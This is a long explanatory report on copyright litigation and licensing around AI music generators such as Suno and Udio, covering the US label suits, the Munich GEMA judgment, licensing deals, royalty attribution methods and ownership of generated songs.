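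He left open how the player works and what the download tools do. YT-DLP typically finds the unscrambling routine in the code of YouTube's player and runs it. Suno can argue that this is using the key that YouTube gives every visitor, as with the borrowed password. The labels can argue that YouTube gives the key only to its player, as the studios argued about discs. This looks like the closer of the two questions, and it will depend on expert evidence about the software.

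, and it will depend on expert evidence about the software.

The YouTube claim could succeed even if training is fair use, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, while section 1201 forbids breaking the lock, whatever happens to the work afterwards. A federal appeals court in New York took roughly this view in a DVD case in 2001, which is bad for Udio. Another appeals court held in 2004 that a section 1201 claim needs some connection to infringement, and on that view a win on fair use might defeat the YouTube claim too. Neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court for Boston has interpreted the provision, so the outcome for Suno is less certain.

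Suno and Udio also argue that the labels can't bring this claim. The statute lets "any person injured" by a violation sue, and the companies say that any injured party would be someone other than a record label. The labels can reply that they own the recordings behind the cipher.

Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests that the downloading could also make the fair use defence easier to defeat. In *Bartz*, Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate wrong from the training. A judge who followed him could excuse Suno's training and still hold the company liable for how it got the files. YouTube isn't a pirate site, though, and the labels had agreed to have their music there.

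### What the labels could win

A copyright owner can ask for statutory damages instead of proving a loss. The court or jury chooses an amount for each work, normally between $750 and $30,000. The amount can rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to think it was infringing.

| Case | Recordings | At $200 | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
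|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udio, first | 333 | $67,000 | $250,000 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Suno, first | 560 | $112,000 | $420,000 | $17 million | $84 million |
| Udio, second | 30,117 | $6 million | $23 million | $904 million | $4.5 billion |
| Suno, second | 60,202 | $12 million | $45 million | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |

The maximum of $9 billion is 200 times the ordinary minimum of $45 million for the same recordings. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, so it could pay the minimum from that money, but the maximum exceeds the company's value. The size of the award depends mostly on what Suno believed, because the labels can get more than $30,000 a work only if they show that it knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Suno can point out that two federal judges have since found training on books to be fair use, which makes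 a belief that its own training was lawful look less reckless. Udio asks to pay $200 a work if it loses.

Settlements give a more realistic guide. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each. At that rate, settling the second Suno suit would cost about $181 million. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's settlement was over a pirated library, not training.

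The totals could also shrink because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, a rule that the appeals court for New York applied to albums in 2010. If Sony's 30,117 recordings came from albums of ten tracks each, the maximum would fall from $4.5 billion to about $450 million. Sony would answer that it also sells the tracks individually, and a later decision by the same court allows separate awards for songs issued as singles.

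Copyright owners also have three years to sue. Suno launched its beta version in July 2023, more than three years before the labels filed their second suit, and it pleads the time limit as a defence. The labels will say that the three years began only when they learned what Suno had copied, and that Suno made new copies for later models.

Damages for the YouTube claim are much lower, at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of the 60,202 recordings counted as one act, the total would be between $12 million and $151 million. The plaintiffs in the second suit might still recover that amount if Suno won on fair use.

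### The publishers' case over lyrics

In the case nearest to a ruling, Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 499 songs. Both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to decide the main questions without a trial. The publishers want her to rule that Anthropic infringed by training Claude on the lyrics and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says that training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

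Suno would find it hard to use the second argument in full because its own software composes the tune, but it could say much the same about users who paste in the words of a famous song. Music Business Worldwide reports that in January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain safeguards against reproducing lyrics, and that in March 2025 Judge Lee refused to issue a preliminary injunction because money could make up for any harm.

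At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee appeared open to fair use. She said that "mash-up" lyrics, which combine existing material into something new, might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that by 30 October she had called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. Her remarks suggest that she may rule differently on exact lyrics, mash-ups, and text that merely benefits from the training. No decision on the motions had been reported by early December.

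On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The ruling appears to be in their second suit, in which they seek about $3 billion. Hong (2026) reports that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell have brought their own case, which also names Amodei and the co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants.

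## The Munich judgment against Suno

No American judge has yet decided whether training a song generator is fair use, but a German court has. On 31 July 2026 Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA in its suit against Suno over six songs. The court applied German law to Suno's service in Germany and American law to the training in the United States. The full judgment, which German lawyers cite as LG München I (2026), relies heavily on six generated tracks, one for each song.

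### The songs and the prompts

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a short description of the style. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They used versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno, which makes two tracks for each prompt. They entered the same prompt several times and chose the track they thought showed the copying most clearly.

| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | Tracks |
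|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of…)", chorus only | Latino pop | 4 | 8 |

Suno's version of "Atemlos" has the same key, tempo and four-part structure as the original, and an almost identical chorus melody. Its chorus phrases end on the same minor chord, where Schlager listeners would expect a major one. The accompaniment is simpler, and the intro and outro are missing.

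Suno's track is a looser match for "Daddy Cool". It changes some of the chords, thins out the bass riff, replaces the funk guitar with a keyboard and has different string parts. The judges still recognised the sung melody and the way the chorus answers the verse.

### From the tracks to a copy in the model

Suno argued that none of the six songs was original enough for copyright. The verse of "Rasputin", for example, resembles a Turkish folk song. The judges listened to all the recordings in court and held that each song reflected its writers' creative choices. In "Rasputin", they pointed to how the writers had joined the folk-like verse to a new chorus. Suno's own expert had accepted some originality in parts of the other five songs, which made this defence hard to sustain.

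The judges concluded that Suno's model had memorised the songs. Suno accepted that it had trained on all six, the prompts contained no notes, and the judges thought the matching tunes in Suno's tracks were too long and complex to be accidents. They also cited Roh and colleagues' experiments with lyrics as evidence that music models can memorise songs.

Under German and EU law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work from which people can perceive it, with or without a device. The copy doesn't have to be exact or be stored in one identifiable place. Suno's model was stored on servers in Germany to respond quickly to users there, so the judges found that Suno had copied the songs in Germany.

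Suno blamed the prompts, arguing that a full set of lyrics largely dictates a song's rhythm and melodic contour. The judges agreed that words influence which syllables fall on strong beats, but not that they determine the pitches, chords or tempo, since anyone can set the same text to a completely different tune. Suno also said that its model had room for less than 1% of its training data. The judges considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model held six songs.

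The court held Suno responsible for the tracks, not the people who typed the prompts, because Suno had chosen the training data and built the model, while the users had no control over the melody. The EU's protection for companies that host other people's material didn't apply, because the tracks were Suno's own. The case would be harder if a user had uploaded a recording of "Forever Young" and asked for a new version, since that user would have supplied the tune.

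### The text and data mining exception

EU law lets companies copy works for automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and correlations. They need lawful access to the works, and rights holders can opt out. Suno argued that this exception covered any copies in its model.

The Munich judges accepted that the exception can apply to AI training. A higher court in Hamburg had taken a similar view in December 2025 in a case about the LAION image dataset, as Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains. The Munich judges found that the exception can cover copies made while collecting and converting files, because those steps prepare the analysis. It does not cover a song that stays in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis. Lawmakers gave rights holders no payment under the exception because they assumed that the copying would do little harm, and the judges saw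 no reason to extend that assumption to songs that the model can play back.

The court also said that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Taken literally, this could rule out most large music models trained without a licence, since no known remedy reliably prevents copying. Another court might read it more narrowly, as applying only to songs that an owner can show the model has memorised.

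The judges also found that Suno lacked lawful access, because it had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to download songs that the site only lets people stream. This ground wouldn't affect a developer that obtained its files lawfully. Because they already had two reasons to reject the exception, the judges didn't rule on whether GEMA's opt-out, a notice on its own website, was valid.

Finally, Suno argued that it had done enough by meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. The judges replied that the Act creates no new exception to copyright. They quoted the EU's code of practice, according to which following the code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law.

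### American training before a German court

GEMA could bring the American training into the case because of a rule for collecting societies. If someone infringes in several places, a society can bring all its claims in one of the courts responsible. When lawmakers drafted the rule in the 1960s, their example was an event organiser who moved from town to town. German courts generally use their rules on which local court should hear a case to decide whether Germany can hear it at all, and the Munich judges did so here. Because Suno offered its service in Munich, GEMA could also sue there over the training in the United States.

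Suno objected that the rule was meant for infringements within Germany. The judges found no such limit in its wording, and said the case had a sufficient link to Germany anyway because GEMA is based there and represents mostly German songwriters. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that only collecting societies can use this route, so Universal could not bring its American case to Munich in the same way.

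Having the power to hear the claim didn't mean that the judges could apply German law to it. Under EU rules, the law of the country where the copying happened decides whether it infringed, so they had to apply the American fair use test. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), they researched American law themselves, partly in the library of the Max Planck Institute in Munich, and declined to appoint an expert. They found all four factors against Suno:

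- **Purpose.** Suno had produced close versions of the songs instead of something new. The judges also treated the bypassing of the cipher as a breach of American law and evidence of bad faith.
- **Nature of the work.** The tracks used the creative parts of the songs, not just facts or ideas.
- **Amount.** American courts have excused copying whole works when the copies stayed out of public view, but Suno's tracks brought the songs to the public.
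- **Market.** Suno's tracks could replace the originals. The judges pointed to YouTube tutorials on making covers of famous songs with Suno, and held that Suno had failed to prove that it did no harm.

They said this case differed from those in which courts ruled for Anthropic and Meta, because the authors who sued had not shown that the models produced close copies of their books.

All four findings rely on the tracks Suno generated, although the cipher also counted under the first factor. The decision is therefore less useful to the American labels than its result suggests, because they don't currently allege that Suno's outputs infringe. Judge Saylor could accept everything the Munich judges found about the six songs and still excuse the training.

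The evidence of market harm was also thin, since tutorials show that people can make covers but not how many listeners choose them over the originals. Still, songwriters have a more direct complaint than record labels, because they earn a fee from a conventional cover and lose it whenever an unlicensed AI version takes that cover's place.

### The claim that failed, and the orders

GEMA lost on one point, its claim that Suno infringed the right to make the songs "available to the public". That right covers on-demand services, where people can get a work whenever they choose. The judges held that it doesn't cover a service that might need 176 identical prompts to produce a song. GEMA said that its other tracks for the six songs infringed too, but it never gave them to the court. It won instead on a broader right to communicate works to the public, so CMS's summary is wrong to say that Suno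 infringed the making-available right.

The judges held that merely offering the model in Germany communicates the six songs to the public, even though a user may have to try many times to hear one of them. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* calls this finding "particularly far-reaching".

The court ordered Suno to stop:

- copying the songs in the United States to train a music model;
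- storing them in a model in Germany;
- offering such a model there;
- reproducing or communicating altered versions such as those in the six tracks.

Each breach could cost Suno up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its use of four of the songs and the revenue from it, and pay damages that the court has not yet calculated. GEMA didn't ask for disclosure or damages for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", for which one of the three co-writers had not signed GEMA's agreement. Once the judgment is final, GEMA can publish the orders in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense.

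The American part of the order may be hard to enforce. The judges noted that a country can enforce judgments abroad only with the other country's consent, so GEMA would probably need an American court's help to stop training there. In Germany, GEMA can enforce each of the four prohibitions before any appeal is over if it puts up €150,000 as security.

The orders refer to versions 3.5 and 4, and the court did not examine version 6. Suno told the court in April that it no longer kept any model on German servers, but the judges disregarded the statement because it came after the hearing. They added that the statement would not have been enough without a binding promise backed by a penalty. Moving the servers could avoid new copies in Germany, but it would not avoid liability for offering the service to German users.

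The judgment was not final when law firms wrote about it in August 2026, and no report of an appeal by Suno had appeared by early September. A losing party normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full judgment, so the deadline has probably passed. It would be surprising if Suno had not appealed, because the judgment would then have become final.

### What the 176 attempts prove

Repeating a prompt doesn't give a model any new information. The software draws from the same probabilities each time, so a tune the model stored but seldom produces might appear only once in several hundred tracks. The number of attempts therefore doesn't rule out storage. It also doesn't show how many were needed, because GEMA submitted only its best track for each song.

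Luck could explain a short match. Suppose a model has learned a style so well that it predicts each note of an unfamiliar song correctly 60% of the time. It would reproduce a particular 16-note hook in about 0.03% of tracks (0.6¹⁶), so the chance of at least one match in 352 tracks would be about 9%. For a 60-note melody, the chance over the same number of tracks would be less than one in 50 billion. Listeners accept a few wrong notes, which makes accidental matches more likely, but the "Atemlos" track also matched the chords and the order of the sections.

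Chance is therefore a poor explanation for "Atemlos". It is more plausible for "Daddy Cool", whose phrases are short, but GEMA had only 28 tracks to choose from. By the same calculation, a 16-note match would occur by chance in 28 tracks less than 1% of the time.

GEMA also entered 3,441 other prompts, which the judges set aside because they didn't concern the six songs. If GEMA tried many songs and sued over the ones Suno copied most closely, the case proves that Suno can copy songs but not how often it does.

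The evidence would have been stronger with a control, such as entering the lyrics of songs written after the model was trained, 176 times each, and comparing the closest tracks with the real tunes. Suno could also have measured how much probability its model gives to the original melodies, a method the judges mentioned. The judges refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the tracks. Morrison Foerster expects the finding that GEMA's prompts were simple and open-ended to be a focus on appeal.

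### The MP3 comparison

The judges explained how a model's parameters can be a copy by comparing the model to an MP3 file, which leaves out sound that people can't hear and still counts as a copy. They also mentioned a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file.

The comparison with MP3 files answers Suno's objections that training loses detail and that no particular part of the model holds a given song. But an MP3 file plays the same recording each time without further input, while Suno's model needs a prompt and random numbers. The judges said that someone with full access to the parameters could retrieve the songs repeatedly and regardless of context. They are right that retrieval could be repeated, because fixing the prompt and the random numbers would produce the same track every time. It is doubtful that retrieval could work regardless of context, since nobody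 has shown a way to get a song out of such a model without giving it some context.

The comparison is still reasonable for the compositions, because GEMA's prompts contained no notes, but the judges didn't have to decide whether the model also stores the recordings.

### Getty, OpenAI and the other suits

The English High Court reached a different result in November 2025, when it held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs that the picture agency Getty Images said had been used to train it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says that the Munich judges directly contradicted that ruling.

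The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Getty argued that a model made by copying its photographs should count as an infringing copy even if it kept none of them, and the judge disagreed. Getty didn't try to prove that the model contained the photographs, whereas GEMA had tracks that a court could compare with the originals. Getty had also dropped its claim over the training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain, and it had no equivalent of the German rule for collecting societies. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case on 10 November 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons.

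GEMA had already won a similar case against OpenAI in Munich on 11 November 2025, over the lyrics of nine German songs. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court found the lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models and held that users who entered simple prompts were not liable for the results. Copying is easier to prove for lyrics than for melodies, because a court can compare the words directly. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second ruling does not independently support the first. OpenAI has appealed, and the outcome will probably affect Suno's position too.

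The EU's Court of Justice may settle the main question before then in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. The court has to consider whether a model's training and outputs infringe copyright and how far the text and data mining exception goes. The Munich judges refused to refer Suno's case to the Court of Justice because they thought its earlier decisions had already made EU law on copying and public communication clear enough. That is hard to reconcile with a pending case on much the same subject.

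The Danish collecting society Koda sued Suno in November 2025, and its Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, has brought a case in Canada. A Danish court applies the same EU directives as the Munich court, so it could adopt the reasoning on memorisation, but it would need its own grounds for judging training done in the United States. Canada has neither the EU exception nor American fair use. Its closest equivalent, fair dealing, covers only listed purposes such as research, private study and parody, so a company there would first have to show that training a commercial song generator fits one of them.

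## Licensing deals between labels and AI companies

Some labels and publishers have started licensing their music to AI companies while courts decide what those companies may copy without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno that November. Each settlement included a licence for new products. Suno's deals let paying users download and release their songs, while Udio keeps users' songs inside its own service.

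### What a licence has to cover

Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* gives the hypothetical example of a planned Udio feature that could turn a Taylor Swift song into a cover in the style of Charli XCX. To offer this feature, Udio needs a training licence from the owners of both the recordings and the compositions. Swift's publishers also have to agree because the cover repeats her tune and words. If listeners would mistake the voice for Charli XCX's, Udio needs her consent too. The contracts also have to settle where users may distribute the finished cover.

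| Permission | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| To train on music | Universal, Warner, Merlin, Kobalt | Warner, BMG, Believe |
| To rework existing songs | Planned, for participating artists | Planned, for participating artists |
| To use names and voices | Artists opt in | Artists opt in |
| To release the results elsewhere | No | Yes for original songs downloaded on a paid plan, no for remixes |

Merlin negotiates for independent labels, Kobalt is a music publisher, and BMG is both a publisher and a label. Believe distributes music for independent artists and owns TuneCore, which lets anyone put songs on streaming platforms.

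Under Warner's deal with Suno, artists seem to have more control over the use of their voices than over training. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, says artists can opt in to the use of their "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs", according to TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*. He doesn't mention training on their recordings, and Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Warner decided which music to hand over. A Warner singer could apparently refuse the use of her voice and still have her albums used for training. Universal's deal with Udio seems to give artists more control, because they opt in to training as well as remixing, according to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*.

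### Udio's walled garden

Universal Music Group (2025) announced a settlement of its lawsuit against Udio that included a payment, licences for both recordings and compositions, and a new platform planned for 2026. After the settlement, Udio stopped letting users download songs. Warner licensed both kinds of rights to Udio three weeks after Universal did (Music Business Worldwide, *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*).

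The platform is a phone app called Starstruck, which Udio is designing for fans rather than musicians. Rights holders will earn royalties each time a fan creates something, according to Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*. The app has four modes:

- Cover puts a song into another artist's style.
- Reimagine keeps the lyrics and replaces the music.
- Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording.
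- Create lets users write words for a chosen artist's voice, within limits on the subject, language and style.

Users have to pick an artist and a recording before they generate anything, and the participating rights holders own the result, according to press coverage that the American Federation of Musicians relies on in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

In July 2026 Udio chose a copy-protection service for its streams that works with Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's systems, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). The service protects streams better than the YouTube cipher that Sony accuses Udio of bypassing, but it can't stop someone from recording the sound as it plays. Starstruck was still forthcoming in September.

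### Suno's capped downloads

Suno settled with Warner in November 2025 and kept its song generator. It agreed to limit downloads and to replace its models with licensed ones, which it did with v6. It also bought the concert-listings service Songkick from Warner, as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reports.

The limits took effect on 3 September 2026. The prices and credit allowances below come from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, and the song counts are based on an assumed five credits per song.

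| Plan | Monthly price | Songs a month | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | About 300 | 7 in total |
| Pro | $8–$10 | 500 | 20 a month |
| Premier | $24–$30 | 2,000 | 60 a month, plus unlimited exports from Suno Studio |

A Pro subscriber can therefore download 4% of the songs the plan allows them to generate, and a Premier subscriber 3%. On either plan, a subscriber who uses the full allowance pays 40 to 50 cents per download, compared with one or two cents per generated song. A song and its separate parts count as one download, and unused downloads expire each month. Warner had announced that free users would get no downloads, so the seven they do get are a small concession.

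Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) presents the caps as a way to make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. They do make this harder for someone with a single account, but the total allowed across all accounts is high. Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios, so even at 20 songs each they could download 40 million a month. By comparison, Deezer was receiving about 2.7 million AI tracks a month in June from all generators combined.

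Suno will also sell extra downloads. Its *Upcoming Changes FAQ* promises Premier subscribers unlimited downloads of their work from Studio, Suno's production software, but doesn't specify whether they can also use Studio to download songs generated elsewhere on the site. If they can, Premier subscribers could use it to get around their download cap.

Suno subscribers can't release or sell a song until they have used a download on it. Remixes of other users' songs still can't be used commercially on any plan. Suno's new terms also forbid users to record or stream-rip its songs, which the labels accuse Suno of doing with their music.

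### Open or closed

A walled garden appeals to labels because a song that never leaves Udio can't compete for royalties on Spotify or be used for streaming fraud. Payment is also easier, because each creation starts from a known artist and recording.

Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, argues for "open studios, not walled gardens", meaning that users should be able to take their songs off the platform. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he turns rough ideas into demos on Suno and finishes the songs with his producers, which would be awkward if he couldn't take the demos off the platform. Kyncl's case for Warner is more commercial, as Suno was growing quickly and he saw a chance to shape its models and earn money from them.

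Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) suggests that Universal signed with Udio because Udio agreed to replace its general song generator with remixing inside the service. Suno wants to offer artist remixes alongside its own generator, which is presumably why Universal is still suing Suno.

Neither approach has much of a track record yet. It is unclear whether fans will pay Udio to rework songs they can't keep. Suno built its $300 million in yearly revenue while paying subscribers had unlimited downloads, so that revenue isn't evidence of how many will stay now that Suno has capped downloads.

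### Remix tools from Spotify and ElevenLabs

Spotify and Universal announced a tool in May 2026 that will let fans make covers and remixes of songs by participating artists and songwriters. The licences cover recordings and compositions, and Spotify will sell the tool as an add-on to Premium. Spotify gave neither a price nor a launch date at the time (Shah, 2026, *Spotify and UMG launch AI music cover and remix tool for fans*). In August it extended the tool to Merlin's labels. Spotify has an advantage over Udio because it already has 293 million subscribers and a royalty system that pays the owners of each song.

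Universal made a similar deal in September with ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices. According to Universal Music Group (2026), the planned platform will offer remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences" with music from participating artists. ElevenLabs will keep it separate from ElevenMusic, its app for generating original songs. Since Universal is willing to license a company that also runs a general song generator, its objection to Suno must involve more than that, probably the unlicensed training and the downloads.

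ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) also lists Universal's licensing deals with the AI music start-up Klay and the chip company Nvidia. Universal and Warner both have partnerships with Stability AI.

### Dividing the money

Brody told Music Business Worldwide that from the launch of v6 "a portion of our revenue" would go to Suno's partners, who decide how to distribute it. He declined to give Axios the financial terms. The public doesn't know how much Suno and Udio paid to settle, what percentage of revenue Suno shares, how it divides that among its partners, or which recordings the deals cover.

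The basis for dividing the money can matter as much as the amount. Suppose a service has $10 million to share among three licensors, whose music accounts for 60%, 30% and 10% of ordinary streaming:

- **Flat share.** Each contract fixes a percentage of revenue in advance. The result depends on bargaining power.
- **Market share.** The licensors get $6 million, $3 million and $1 million, whatever people generate. This favours the biggest catalogues.
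- **Payment by use.** The service pays the owner of each song that a fan reworks. If 40% of remixes start from the smallest licensor's songs, it gets $4 million.
- **Attribution.** The service estimates how much each training song contributed to an output and pays in proportion.

The royalties reported for Starstruck depend on which recordings are used. Royalties for most Suno songs can't be calculated this way, because someone who asks for a slow country ballad hasn't chosen an existing recording. Attribution, or working out which training recordings influenced a song, would solve the problem if anyone could do it reliably.

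The most literal way to measure a song's contribution is to train the model again without it and see how much less likely the same output becomes. Nobody can afford to do that for each of several million songs. A statistical shortcut called the influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

change in loss on output x without song z ≈ (1/n) · g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training songs. The lists g(x) and g(z) show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on the output and on the song, respectively, and H describes how the total loss curves around the model's current parameters. Roughly, the estimate is large when a change that helped the model fit the song also helped it produce the output. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is four billion billion entries for a model with two billion parameters, so software has to approximate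 H crudely, and the estimates can be far off.

An exact calculation would still be a poor basis for payment because catalogues overlap. Suppose listeners score a model at 80 when it trains on catalogues A and B, 60 with A alone, 50 with B alone and 0 with neither. Removing A costs 30 points and removing B costs 20, which leaves 30 of the 80 unexplained. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what each catalogue adds over every order in which the two could have arrived:

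A = ½ · (60 − 0) + ½ · (80 − 50) = 45

B = ½ · (50 − 0) + ½ · (80 − 60) = 35

These shares add up to 80. With ten licensors, the method requires a separate model for each of the 1,023 combinations of their catalogues. Training them all would cost about $5.5 million in chip rental if each model were the size of SongBloom. Suno could afford that, or it could test a sample of the combinations. This would give a price for each catalogue, but the labels would still have to divide the money among songs.

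A method that needs less computation is to compare an output with the training songs and pay the owners of the closest matches. But the detectors in the Neutune audit missed copies or raised many false alarms, and ordinary outputs resemble their sources much less than near-copies do. Similarity also doesn't prove influence, since a generated ballad can sound like a recording that the model never trained on.

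In June 2026 Warner announced that it was buying Sureel, a start-up that tracks how AI systems use artists' work, according to Youbeat's *The Labels Struck the AI Deals* (2026). Youbeat describes the tracking as exact, but none of these attribution methods can guarantee exact results. If Sureel's software ever divides money among several labels, the other labels may not want a competitor to do the measuring.

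### The musicians' union sues

Labels pay artists their share of licensing money under each artist's contract. Session musicians, who play on other people's recordings, typically earn a fee for the session. Their North American union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner on 5 June 2026. It says the labels took settlement money from the AI companies and licensed recordings for training without paying the musicians who played on them.

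The union relies on a clause in its collective agreement with the labels. If a label uses a recording made since January 1954 for a purpose outside the agreement, it has to pay the musicians what they would have earned under the union's agreement for that purpose. The label also has to tell the union which recordings it has licensed, to whom and for what. The union alleges that Universal and Warner did neither.

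Universal moved to dismiss the case in August. It argues that the clause sets no price itself and only uses one from another union agreement. No agreement covers AI, so in Universal's view the clause requires "no payment at all" (Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit*). The union's lawyer had conceded at a July hearing that no AI rate exists. Warner filed its own motion. It had earlier accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales" while the two sides bargain over a new agreement.

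Judge Edgardo Ramos seemed sceptical at the hearing. He noted that the labels were presumably profiting from the licences and asked why they shouldn't pay the music's authors. Universal's lawyer agreed with his summary that the musicians may deserve something but the amount is a matter for bargaining.

In its answer of 4 September, described in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* (2026), the union says its reading of the clause is plausible, which is enough to avoid dismissal. It also points to existing rates for sampling, which apply when someone encodes part of a recording for playback in another song. Those rates are a poor fit for AI training, because a model normally generates new sound. The union also cites its special rates for video games and foreign licences, which followed earlier disputes about what the agreement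 covered. But the two sides resolved those disputes by bargaining, which supports the labels at least as well as the union.

The claim about notice looks stronger because it doesn't depend on a rate. Winning only that claim might bring the musicians no money, but it would force the labels to identify the recordings they licensed. Judge Ramos has paused the exchange of evidence and encouraged both sides to keep bargaining. Written arguments on dismissal were due to finish on 11 September.

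### Who owns a generated song

Brody says that paying subscribers own what they generate on Suno, but the contract gives them less. According to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* (2026), Suno transfers to them its rights in "any Output owned by Suno" but does not guarantee that copyright exists in any output. Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* reports that, after the Warner deal, Suno's help pages told subscribers that "you generally are not considered the owner of the songs". Yet Dynamoi's *Can You Sell Suno Music?* quotes a January 2026 help page under which they "own the songs".

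The confusion arises partly because American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in 2025, in a case about an AI-generated picture. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the result to be its author. Parts that a person creates are still protected. If a parent writes the words of a birthday song and Suno does the rest, the parent owns the words, but anyone can copy the tune and the recording. A producer who rewrites the melody and replaces the singing can claim copyright in those parts.

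*They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, from the British composers' body PCAM, calls Suno's transfer of ownership legally meaningless because Suno has no copyright to transfer. That is mostly right for the United States, though the contract still prevents Suno from claiming ownership of the song. The position is less clear in Britain, where a 1988 law protects some computer-generated works with no human author, and lawyers disagree about its scope.

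A subscriber can therefore sell a fully generated song but probably can't stop an American rival from copying it. A label that signs an AI act has the same problem. Reworked songs are different because the original composition remains protected. Brody says ownership will differ when Suno introduces artist remixes. Suno also warns in its terms that rights holders may be entitled to revenue when users distribute songs on other platforms, but it doesn't specify which rights holders or songs.

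Subscribers also carry most of the risk if a song turns out to copy someone else's. In the United States, a subscriber who releases such a song could face damages that normally start at $750 per work. Suno caps its liability to each user at $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater, so the limit for someone paying $10 a month is $100.

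## How streaming services and distributors handle generated tracks

A paying Suno subscriber may release a downloaded song, but normally needs a distributor to get it onto Spotify or Apple Music. Distributors send recordings to the streaming services and pass the royalties back. DistroKid, the largest distributor for independent musicians, charges a flat fee and says it delivers about 40% of all new music released worldwide (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*).

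The distributor can check a file before sending it to a streaming service, which can check it again, label it and decide whether to recommend it. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide the royalty pool by share of streams, according to Michigan Public, so plays by bots take money from everyone else paid from the pool unless the service detects them.

Generated tracks seem to come disproportionately through DistroKid. Boles cites a report by the Streaming Integrity Initiative, an anti-fraud project of the record industry's trade body, IFPI. The report covers 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to IFPI's charts in early 2026. Suno generated 90.4% of them, and DistroKid distributed 75.8%, nearly twice its share of all new music. Tracks submitted to charts may not be typical of AI uploads, though.

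### Traces of the decoder

The decoders in most song generators turn latents into sound in stages, usually with transposed convolution layers, which leave a faint regular pattern in the audio. According to Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, a single layer that multiplies a rate of f values a second by k leaves ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks in the spectrum, spaced f hertz apart. For example, a layer that raises the rate from 11,025 to 44,100 has k = 4 and leaves three peaks, at 0, 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. Several layers together leave a more complicated set of peaks.

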